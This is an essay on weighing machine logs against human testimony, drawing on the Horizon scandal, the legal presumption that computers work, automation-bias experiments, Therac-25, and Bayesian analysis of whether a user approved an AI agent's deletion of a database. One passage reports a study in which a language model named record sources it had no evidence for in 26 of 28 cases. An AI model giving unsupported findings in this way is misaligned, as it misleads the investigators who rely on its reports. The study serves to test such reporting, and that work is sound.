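Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution at Misra's trial. About two weeks earlier, he had written a paper on a bug that affected about 60 branches. The bug removed discrepancies from a branch's screen but left them in the central accounts. According to notes of a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office, it could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. The defence received neither the paper nor the notes.

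Horizon had other bugs. At a branch in Falkirk in 2005, the counters stopped sharing data properly and Horizon counted a transfer of cash twice. A Fujitsu engineer wrote internally that the fault had been around for years and "affects a number of sites most weeks". In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington recorded a delivery of £8,000 to a smaller outlet. The screen seemed to freeze, so she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made her appear £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplications at 88 branches over five years.

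Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's records remotely. In the first version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that looked as if the subpostmaster had made it. The Post Office publicly denied that remote alteration was possible and admitted it only after about 550 subpostmasters had sued.

That lawsuit, Bates v Post Office, led to two important judgments in 2019. In March, Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's argument that signing the accounts bound subpostmasters to figures they had disputed. In December, he found that software bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu could alter branch data without the subpostmaster knowing. He likened the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Much of the evidence that Horizon's records were unreliable came from Fujitsu's own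 error log and fault reports, which the Post Office had resisted handing over.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in R v Hamilton. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon and had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", treating a shortfall shown on the system as a real loss unless the accused could show otherwise. In 2024 Parliament overturned most of the other convictions by statute.

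The same thing happened before Horizon with Capture, a program that some branches ran on individual computers in the 1990s. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, a Capture user who explained to a judge why she thought the computer was wrong. According to his speech in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), the judge dismissed her explanation out of hand. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. Beamish complained in a later debate, also on Parallel Parliament, that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

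### The presumption that the computer was working

The law of England and Wales also favours the log. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer document as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If there is such evidence, the party relying on the computer must prove that it was working. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

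The repeal followed a 1997 recommendation from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Section 69 had become a burden on parties whose computers nobody doubted, and it was often a mere formality. In 1993, for example, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working. The Commission also relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by incorrect input.

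Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and Thomas (2020) argued against that view in *The Law Commission Presumption Concerning the Dependability of Computer Evidence*. They argued that software of any size contains faults, many of which appear only under an unusual combination of circumstances. A program can therefore run well for nearly everyone and fail for a few people without any visible sign, so the fact that a system seems to be working is very weak evidence that a disputed entry is correct. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, adds that computer scientists themselves do not presume that all software is reliable.

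The presumption's role in the Horizon convictions is less clear than campaigners often suggest. An article on the Post Office Scandal website, *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The government has made a related argument, that the injustice came from failures of disclosure. A prosecutor can hide a bug under any rule of evidence, and when the government called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, it conceded that a change would not protect against every kind of failure, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*.

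This is partly right, because under section 69 the Post Office could have asked Jenkins to vouch for Horizon, and in several cases it relied on his evidence anyway. But the presumption makes poor disclosure more damaging. A defendant needs some reason to doubt the computer before a court will order the owner to hand over its fault records, and that reason would usually be in those records.

### The attempt to change it

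The call for evidence closed in April 2025. The ministry proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude evidence that a device captures, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of a phone's contents. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing, proposed a similar division between the direct output of a computer process and recordings of human action. Mason objects that the phone reports also depend on accurate software. An AI agent's approval record would also be hard to classify, because it is presented as a record of a human click but what counts as a click is determined by software.

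On 11 February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But criminal courts handle emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency every day, and she feared that having to prove that every computer was reliable could bring them to a standstill. She did see "a very different case" for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, pointed out that two earlier ministers had given almost the same answer, and asked how computer evidence could remain above the law if it is everywhere.

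Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and proposed a narrower one on 10 March. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. A court would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. That answers most of the cost objection, since few people dispute a licensing printout. In the same debate, as recorded on Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, quoted a letter in which Levitt said that France, Germany and India all require more proof of reliability. Arbuthnot observed that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The Conservative front bench also said that the need to remove the presumption was now clear.

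Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew again. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The drafts were meant to improve compliance with existing law on hearsay from computers, and the committee warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working. The rules the committee made on 29 June did not change the hearsay provisions, and no later change is known.

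The presumption still stands, and new procedural rules may not be able to remove it because it is part of the common law. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law.

### Machine testimony and Rule 707

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, compares the risks of machine output to those of hearsay. When a witness repeats what somebody else said, courts worry that the absent speaker may have lied, misperceived, forgotten or been unclear. The rule against hearsay exists largely because nobody can cross-examine that person. Roth argues that a machine's output can carry comparable risks when a party offers it as proof of what it states. A designer can build in a falsehood, an operator can enter the wrong data, the program can analyse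 good data badly, and the output can be ambiguous. Her argument does not require machines to have beliefs or intentions.

Roth accepts that cross-examining a machine makes no sense, but she proposes safeguards suited to machines rather than a ban on such evidence. The opposing party could inspect the program or run it on inputs they choose, see its earlier outputs and known errors, and use inconsistent results to challenge it at trial. For some kinds of output, the law could also require corroboration. Misra's lawyers needed Horizon's record of known errors much more than they needed extra time to question Jenkins.

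A proposed rule for US federal courts takes up part of this idea. Rule 702 already requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a party might avoid that test by offering a program's conclusion without an expert. The version of Rule 707 in US Courts' *Jan 29 hearing schedule and testimony packet* would apply the Rule 702 requirements to machine-generated evidence offered this way, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

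A year later the committee declined to move it forward. The revised draft in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, and the committee planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

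Rule 707 would put the burden on the party offering the evidence, the reverse of the English presumption. But it would probably not have helped the subpostmasters, because the revised draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whereas Horizon added up transactions. A car's pedal reading would probably fall outside that definition too. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions", which might have covered an accounting program's finding that money was missing.

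### Experiments on automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop checking because a machine is present. Psychologists call this automation bias, and changing the burden of proof would not change it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students fly a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid missed an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

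Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

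Neither experiment asked anyone to choose between a log and another person's word, so the percentages don't apply to investigations. But the students followed the aid even with a perfectly accurate source in front of them, while an investigator usually has only the account of an upset person who can't explain what went wrong.

### Burns that the machine had not recorded

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). After the first, in Georgia, the patient told the technician that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was impossible. After a later injury in Yakima, Washington, AECL wrote to the hospital that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". It added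 that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had already investigated an overdose in Ontario.

In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during treatment. The machine had stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and its display showed 6 of the 202 prescribed units delivered. The operator, who was used to such interruptions, resumed treatment, and the patient felt a second jolt. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineer found nothing that could have given him a shock. The hospital put the machine back into use, and three weeks after the first accident the machine fatally overdosed another patient.

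The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then sat down with the operator, who remembered what she had typed. She had entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. If an operator finished such a correction within eight seconds, the software could leave the machine with a powerful beam and nothing in place to spread it. Hager and the operator practised until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The display had shown an underdose because the radiation overwhelmed the sensors that measured it.

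The first Tyler patient correctly reported that something had hit him but mistook it for electricity. An investigator who checked only his explanation would have rejected a true account of an injury. The operator supplied the most useful evidence, because the key fact was how fast she had typed.

### Exact figures, missing entries and hindsight

People easily mistake precision for accuracy. Misra was accused of stealing £74,609.84, but accounting software gives totals to the penny whether or not they are right. AECL's safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, with no apparent basis for the figure.

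Investigators may also assume that an event missing from the log didn't happen. Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's Horizon records remotely, and the records might show no sign of it. Investigators could make the same mistake about a brief press on the brake between two samples, or an agent's action that its software never recorded.

Hindsight makes the user look careless. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should pay for a bridge guard to prevent a possible flood, and 24% said yes. They told others that the flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent in not hiring the guard, and 57% said yes. An agent's log can have a similar effect. For example, a warning on line 312 stands out to an investigator who knows that the database is gone, but the user may have seen it among three hundred harmless lines.

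Usually only a system's owner or supplier understands its log well enough to explain it, and they choose and pay the expert. In 2013 the Post Office's own lawyers advised that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert by failing to mention bugs he knew about. He told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained that duty to him. Both could be true, and the Post Office was responsible for instructing him. Cost also mattered, because the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu covered a limited number of requests for the detailed audit data each year. In many cases Post Office investigators never obtained that data and believed a summary of the log instead.

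### Why the log often deserves to win

If an investigator had to follow one source in every case without checking, the log would usually be the better choice. Event data recorders have small measured errors, while drivers are often sure that they pressed a pedal they never touched. Witnesses can also forget details over a weekend or change their accounts after talking to a colleague, but the entries in a log stay the same.

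People can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. A scandal like Horizon could have that effect on jurors.

Rejecting sound logs would hurt people too. The Ministry of Justice notes that digital evidence is common in rape and serious sexual offence cases, where phone records may be the main support for a complainant's account. Logs also clear innocent people. In 2017 a rape trial in London collapsed when police belatedly disclosed messages from the complainant's phone that supported the defendant, Liam Allan, who had maintained his innocence for nearly two years. Even in the Horizon appeals, the court upheld three of the 42 convictions because the case against those people did not depend on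 Horizon. When Parliament quashed the remaining convictions together, ministers accepted that some guilty people would probably benefit.

The Post Office mistakenly treated Horizon as beyond question, even after being told of specific bugs. A court would make the same kind of mistake if it presumed every computer unreliable.

### Before opening the log

The most useful precaution takes little effort: before opening the log, the investigator writes down every plausible explanation and what the log should contain if each were true. When a user denies approving a deletion, the explanations include that she approved it knowingly, that she clicked without reading, that someone else was using her session, and that the software recorded an approval nobody gave. If the last were true, the log should show approvals at oddly regular intervals, or at times when her computer was locked. An investigator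 who has written this down will check for those patterns instead of stopping at the word "approved", as one who opened the log first probably would.

*The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo et al., 2024) found some support for this order of work. People judged whether defendants were guilty, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Wrong advice misled them more when they saw it before making their own judgement. Forensic scientists use a similar method when they examine a crime-scene fingerprint and record what they see before looking at the suspect's.

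Investigators should also have to explain how they checked the log. In a follow-up to their simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. A supervisor can ask investigators to write down what they would expect to see if an entry were false, and whether anyone looked for it.

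The investigator should ask the log's owner in writing for its list of known errors and the number of similar complaints, including those the helpline closed as user error. If several hundred subpostmasters report the same unexplained shortfall to a helpline, that is good evidence of a fault, but only someone who can see all the calls can know this. Someone who sees a single case is likely to suspect the subpostmaster of theft or poor bookkeeping. An expert whom the owner does not employ or pay should then read the raw entries, with the operator in the room if possible, as Hager did in Tyler.

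## Weighing the log against the human account

If the log and the human account still disagree after the investigator has tested the log and recorded the account, the next step is to write down exactly what the log shows and what the person claims. Suppose an AI agent has deleted a company's customer database. The log has the entry "approved" beside the deletion, and the user says, "I never approved that," but neither statement is precise enough to test.

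A testable claim gives a time, a person, an action and a target. The log might record that at 14:02:10 the permission software let the agent delete the customer database and attributed this to the user. The user might say that she never clicked "yes" on a request naming that database. She should confirm the wording of her claim, and an engineer who knows the software should confirm the wording of the claim taken from the log. Stated this way, both claims could be true, because the software may have relied on a broader permission she gave that morning.

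### Five kinds of disagreement

| Kind | Example | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent | The recorder shows a floored accelerator, and the driver says he passed out, as in Katy | Assume both claims are true and look for one sequence of events that fits them |
| Timing | The log puts the deletion before the approval, and the user remembers the reverse | Convert every time to one clock and put the events in order again |
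| Meaning of a field | The log has "approved", and the user says nobody asked her | Read the documentation for that software version, then find out by experiment what triggers the entry |
| Perception | The log records a warning, and the user says there was none | Find out whether the warning reached her screen, for how long, and what she was doing |
| Real contradiction | The log records a click on a request naming the database, and the user says she never clicked it | Check that both claims concern the same event, at the same time and in the same sense |

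The times in a log can be wrong. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, compared the clocks of 355 university computers and found four that were more than six years slow. He also warns that a time-zone mistake in a request to an internet provider can lead the provider to name the wrong customer. Entry numbers can also be unreliable. According to *Monitoring usage*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent's logs, the event counter restarts when a user resumes a session in a new process. A later event can then have a lower number than an earlier one, so an investigator who sorted by number might put a deletion before its approval.

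Field names in a log are engineers' shorthand, and reading them as plain English can mislead. In a harassment case that Casey describes, a computer failed to record the main suspect's logout, so his session appeared to last five days, 16 hours and 44 minutes. The login record therefore seemed to show him using the computer at the time of one of the acts. A separate log of running programs showed no activity under his account and pointed to someone else.

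Approval fields have the same problem. In Anthropic's logs, the label "user_temporary" marks a permission the user gave for one action or for the rest of the session. Only the click gets this label when a person works with the agent directly, but when another program runs the agent, later actions covered by the same permission get it too. Before version 2.1.216, the software also recorded some failed permission requests as "user_reject", so a log could show a refusal that no human had made.

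To judge what the user saw, the investigator has to separate what the software stored from what it displayed. The agent OpenClaw keeps its reasoning and the details of its tool calls on disk, but *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* found that with some model providers the agent forwards only the final text to the user. A line in the transcript such as "this will also remove the backups" might never have reached her. If it did, she may say "there was no warning" and mean "I didn't see one", which could easily be true if the message appeared for two seconds.

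*Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* (Juchli, Taroni and Aitken, 2025) calls evidence "contradicting" when two reports of the same event support different conclusions, and "conflicting" when the reports concern different events. If the log records a click at 14:02 and the user denies it, the reports contradict each other and at least one is wrong. If a door record shows that she left the building at 13:55, it conflicts with the log, but both may be accurate because someone else may have used her session. The investigator should look for that person before deciding which record to distrust.

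### Did the user approve the deletion?

If the log and the testimony really contradict each other, or the investigator can't rule that out, the investigator can combine the evidence using likelihood ratios, the measure used earlier for a missing log. The investigator starts with the odds of an explanation before considering the disputed evidence (the prior odds), then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

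The two competing explanations are that the user clicked "yes" on a request to delete the database and that she didn't. The figures are illustrative.

1. The prior odds are 3 to 1 that she approved it, or 75%, perhaps because she had approved most of the agent's requests that week.
2. The log has the entry "approved". If she did approve the deletion, the probability of that entry is 0.99. If she didn't, it is still 0.6, because the software writes the same word when a session-wide permission covers the action. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.6, or 1.65.
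3. The user denies it. The probability of a denial is 0.3 if she approved the deletion, since people forget clicks and sometimes lie, and 0.9 if she didn't. The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third.
4. The odds become 3 × 1.65 × ⅓, which is 1.65 to 1, or about 62%.

The log entry moved the odds less than her denial did, even though it looked decisive. The 0.99 is the probability of the log entry if she approved the deletion, not the probability that she approved it. It is of little use without the 0.6, which is the probability of the same entry if she did not approve.

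Now suppose the company finds a screen recording that appears to show her clicking "yes" on the request, and such a recording is 20 times more likely if she approved the deletion than if she didn't. The odds that she approved it rise to 33 to 1, a probability of about 97%. This calculation is valid only if the recording is independent of the log. Some monitoring tools reconstruct the screen from events that the software logged, so the recording could repeat a mistake in the log.

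### Why independence matters

In the next case, a driver insists that he braked, but his car sped up and hit a wall. Either he pressed the accelerator by mistake or a faulty pedal sensor made the car accelerate. The prior odds, again chosen for illustration, are 100 to 1 for driver error. The probability that a driver would deny pressing the wrong pedal is 0.6 if he had pressed it and 0.95 if the car had malfunctioned. The likelihood ratio for the denial is therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers the odds of driver error to about 63 to 1.

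The log shows the accelerator fully pressed. How much that adds depends on where the reading came from.

| Source of the log's reading | Probability if the driver erred | Probability if the sensor failed | Ratio | Final odds for driver error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The suspected sensor | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | About 125 to 1 |
| A separate sensor | 0.99 | 0.001 | 990 | About 62,500 to 1 |

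A sensor fault that makes the car accelerate may well also put a false pedal reading in the log, so a reading from the suspected sensor only doubles the odds of driver error. Both results still heavily favour driver error, but with the shared sensor this is mostly because of the prior odds. If the investigator had started at even odds, the final odds would be 1.25 to 1, or 56%, with the shared sensor and about 625 to 1 with the separate one.

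The 0.001 also needs checking, because two sensors on one power supply can fail together. A camera pointed at the driver's feet is a better check. The Star's *Are pedal cams the answer to S. Korea's traffic disputes* (2024) reports that footage of a taxi crash in Seoul in November 2023 showed the driver pressing the accelerator by mistake. *No evidence of 'unintended acceleration' in cars* (Moon, 2024) reports that forensic analysts found marks from the accelerator on the sole of the driver's shoe after a 2024 crash near Seoul's City Hall that killed nine pedestrians. An electronic fault could not have left those marks, but they may show only where his foot was on impact.

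Two pieces of evidence can be partly independent, as Juchli and colleagues show with pregnancy tests on a cow. A blood test and a urine test both detect the hormone progesterone, while a scan detects the foetus itself. In their illustrative figures, one positive hormone test multiplies the odds of pregnancy by about 50. A second multiplies them by only about a further 2, because it mostly confirms what the first showed about the hormone. On their logarithmic scale for weight of evidence, the second test carries about 82% less weight than it would alone.

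A positive scan multiplies the odds by 99 whether or not anyone has done the hormone tests. Any number of hormone tests together can multiply the odds by at most 99, because being certain about the hormone would multiply them by only that much. Similarly, ten logs that all depend on one pedal sensor can't give an investigator more evidence than that sensor's reading could.

For the same reason, the multiplication should include only the account the user gave before she saw the log, plus anything new she can explain about the entry.

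### Where the numbers come from

Some inputs can come from data. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) uses machine learning to classify a phone owner's activity from traces on the phone, and reports the strength of that evidence as likelihood ratios. Earlier research on digital traces mostly dealt with a single quantity the device reported, such as location or distance. Investigators of AI agents will rarely have data this good, but they can read the software's documentation and replay the task to see how often "approved" appears without a click.

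A base rate from past cases can supply the prior odds. Moon reports that South Korea's National Forensic Service examined 364 claims of sudden acceleration between 2020 and 2024, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator in all 321 cases it could analyse. If those cases were representative, an investigator could be 95% confident that the true rate of car faults was below about 1%, which is close to the 100 to 1 odds in the pedal example.

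That figure would be a poor starting point for the shared-sensor case. The agency relied mainly on event data recorders, so if a fault had put a false pedal reading in a recorder, the agency might have counted that crash as driver error. All the drivers in the sample had also blamed the car, so the rate already reflects denials, and multiplying by the denial's ratio would count the same evidence twice. The remaining 43 cars were too damaged for a full analysis. If all of them had malfunctioned, which is very unlikely, the odds would be only about 7.5 to 1.

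When an input is uncertain, the investigator should vary it and see whether the finding changes. For the deleted database, changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Probability of approval without the recording | With the recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 97% |
| Prior odds are even | 35% | 92% |
| The user would probably deny it either way (0.8 and 0.9) | 81% | 99% |
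| The software writes "approved" just as often without her approval (0.99) | 50% | 95% |
| The software rarely writes "approved" without her approval (0.05) | 95% | Over 99% |

The result can change from 50% to 95% depending on what one word in the log means, so an hour with the software's engineers would probably help more than interviewing her again about what she remembers. If there is an independent recording, the disputed inputs matter much less.

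### Objections to using numbers

Graeme Horsman, who writes on digital forensics, argued in 2020 that examiners should stop trying to quantify uncertainty, calling a probability based on an examiner's own judgement "arbitrary and therefore meaningless". Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, replied that a personal probability still needs a justification. They cite European guidelines that require examiners to record the basis for each figure in the case file, and say a vague appeal to experience can't replace published research. An examiner who refuses to give a number is just as uncertain and gives other people less to check.

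They are right about how to reason, but Horsman's worry is fair when it comes to reporting. A manager who reads "62%" will probably assume somebody measured it. The investigator should round the result, give a range, and list the inputs beside it so readers can substitute their own.

This also partly answers an objection from Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at the US standards institute. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), they accept that the method can guide one person's own decisions, but argue that the theory doesn't justify an expert giving a personal ratio to someone else who must decide. They recommend working out how the ratio changes under different sets of assumptions. Many forensic statisticians disagree with them about the theory, and *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network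 of Forensic Science Institutes among the supporters of likelihood ratios. Both sides would still want an investigator to state the assumptions.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how often most software writes a false approval. If 300 test deletions produce no false approval, the rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, but the incident may have involved a rare combination of circumstances that the tests never reproduced.

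The investigator can instead ask how high the rate would have to be to change the finding. In the deletion example without the recording, the finding reaches 95% only if the software writes "approved" in no more than about 5% of cases where the user hadn't approved the action. Engineers may be able to say whether the rate is above or below 5% even if they can't estimate it exactly. If they can't say even that, the investigator shouldn't report 95%.

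Using base rates may be unfair to a driver, because they can put the odds that he was at fault at 100 to 1 before anyone has looked at his car. Leaving them out can be just as misleading. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a bullet that matches a gun with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the gun was one of 100,000 equally likely candidates, the odds that it fired the bullet are still only about 1 to 10.

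A safety investigator looking for the most likely cause should therefore use a sound base rate. Someone making a finding against a named person should also show the result starting from even odds, so that readers can see how much of the case rests on evidence about that person. For the driver with the shared sensor, that result was 56%. The rest of the case against him comes from what other drivers did, and no one should discipline or convict him on that alone. A base rate that reflects earlier investigators' assumptions is even worse. The Post Office, for example, could have counted its own convictions as evidence that shortfalls usually meant theft.

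### Casey's certainty scale

Investigators who don't want to use numbers can use Casey's 2002 scale, which rates digital evidence mainly by how well protected it is and whether independent sources agree.

| Level | Evidence | Casey's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, with missing entries or signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
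| C2 | A single source without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too thin for a firm conclusion or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent sources that agree but lack protection | Probable |
| C5 | Several protected, independent sources that agree, with small uncertainties such as clock error | Almost certain |
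| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Casey thought no C6 evidence existed. He applied the scale to a 1995 murder case in which the suspect said he had been at work. The alibi depended largely on the recorded time of a network device's last configuration. The device had no clock of its own and took the time from a Macintosh that the suspect controlled, so he could have faked it. Casey rated the recorded time C2 because it showed no sign of tampering but was easy to falsify.

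The scale is quick to use, and a judge can follow it without any mathematics. It also requires the examiner to consider whether two sources are independent. But it mainly measures integrity, not accuracy. In the deletion example, a signed "approved" could reach C4, "probable", even if nobody had approved that particular action. Casey warned that the levels apply to the data and not to conclusions drawn from them, but a hurried reader could easily miss this distinction.

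Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, partly fixes this by asking examiners to rate the evidence under each rival hypothesis. A signed "approved" fits a session-wide permission almost as well as an individual click, so it should get a similar rating under both. The examiner would then see that the signed approval does little to distinguish the two hypotheses, as the ratio of 1.65 also shows.

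The scale has no level for a human account and no rule for how far a credible denial should lower confidence in a C4 log. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* (AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha) combines the scale with Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating odds used above. A simpler option is to describe the log with Casey's levels and then weigh it against the account separately, in numbers or in words.

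### When "undetermined" is the right finding

The investigator should report a point as undetermined if reasonable changes to the inputs move the probability across the inquiry's threshold. Without the screen recording, the probability that the user approved the deletion ranged from 35% to 95%. The central figure of 62% would count as "more likely than not" but falls short of the Australian safety bureau's 66% threshold, and the investigator has no good reason to trust the central figure over the others. A point is also undetermined if all the surviving evidence passed through the component under suspicion and nothing else favours one explanation strongly enough.

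Investigators shouldn't use "undetermined" to avoid an awkward finding. With an independent recording, every row of the table is at 92% or more, so an investigator in an ordinary workplace inquiry who still called the disputed point undetermined would be protecting someone. A criminal court might still reasonably want more.

People and AI models both tend to answer questions even when the evidence is insufficient. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on logs of AI agents carrying out simulated banking tasks. The models were asked which earlier record an agent had cited as its source for a detail such as an account number. In one version, the researchers withheld the table linking the agent's citation labels to the records. In 28 cases nobody could answer without that table, so the right response was to say that the evidence was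 insufficient. One of the models, Claude Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of them.

In 22 of those 26 cases, Sonnet's guess matched the full record. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted these answers as correct, but Yun and colleagues counted them as unsupported. An investigator should apply the same standard to findings about people. A guess that the user approved the deletion may be right, but she can't challenge it the way she can challenge evidence. The result is also a reason to check any finding by an AI model that has read the logs, even one that seems obviously correct.

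An undetermined finding should state what the investigator established, which explanations remain, whether the evidence favours one of them, and what would have settled the point. For the deleted database without a recording, it might read:

"The log contains an approval for the deletion at 14:02. The software writes the same entry for an individual click and for an earlier session-wide permission, and we could not establish which produced this one. Before she saw the log, the user denied approving the deletion. We have not determined whether she approved it. A recording of her screen would probably have settled this, but the company keeps recordings for only 30 days and we asked on day 41."

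The wording should keep observations apart from inferences. In Casey's example, an examiner writes that two people did not communicate, when the examiner knows only that the search found no communications. Casey also tells examiners to avoid phrases such as "appears to be" and "could be", because they don't tell the reader how strong the evidence is. "Undetermined" needs the same care, since some readers will take it to mean 50% and others that the person got away with something.

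Later readers also should not count an undetermined case for either side. The headline on Moon's article reports no evidence of unintended acceleration, but the 43 cars too damaged for a full analysis are not evidence that drivers caused those crashes. In the 1995 murder case, the police did not collect the Macintosh in their first search, so nobody could determine conclusively whether the recorded time was genuine. The suspect's alibi remained unconfirmed, and he was convicted. The other evidence may have justified the conviction, but the police's inability to check the alibi did not show that it was false.

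## Deciding who is at fault

Establishing that the user clicked "yes" on a request to delete the customer database doesn't settle whether she was at fault. She may have read the request and taken the risk, or she may have clicked without reading because her manager had told everyone to stop holding up the agent. The log entry would be the same in both cases, but most people would judge her differently.

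*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reviews psychological theories of blame, distinguishes between causing an outcome, being responsible for it, and deserving blame for it. The judgement depends on whether the person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely, which logs rarely record. American tort law uses similar factors to divide responsibility for a harm by percentage, a practice called comparative fault. Courts consider how risky each party's conduct was, how aware the party was of the risk, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm.

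### Five questions for each party

Four kinds of party may share the fault. The operator uses or supervises the system, the deployer is the organisation that put it into use, and the developer built it. A tool supplier provides something the system acts through, such as a hosted database. One company can have several of these roles.

| Question | Operator | Deployer | Developer | Tool supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
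| What did it know? | What the screen or road showed, and what training covered | Earlier incidents, and how staff really used the system | Test results, known bugs and complaints | How customers' agents used its service |
| What could it control? | The brake, or the "approve" button | Staffing, permissions and supervision | Design, warnings and default settings | Limits on access, delays before deletion, backups |
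| How much time did it have? | Often seconds | Weeks or months | Months or years | Months or years |
| What had it promised? | To follow the job's rules | To supervise staff and protect customers | Whatever the manual and advertising claimed | Whatever its documentation and contract claimed |
| What could it have foreseen? | The danger of looking away or not reading | That people stop watching a system that rarely fails | Misuse, and failures that tests had revealed | That somebody would misuse an over-powerful credential |

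The evidence for most of these answers is in emails, training records, bug lists and contracts, not in the incident log. Investigators can easily neglect the question about time because they concentrate on the last few seconds, when only the operator and the machine were acting. The deployer and developer made their decisions earlier and had time to think about them.

### The crash in Tempe

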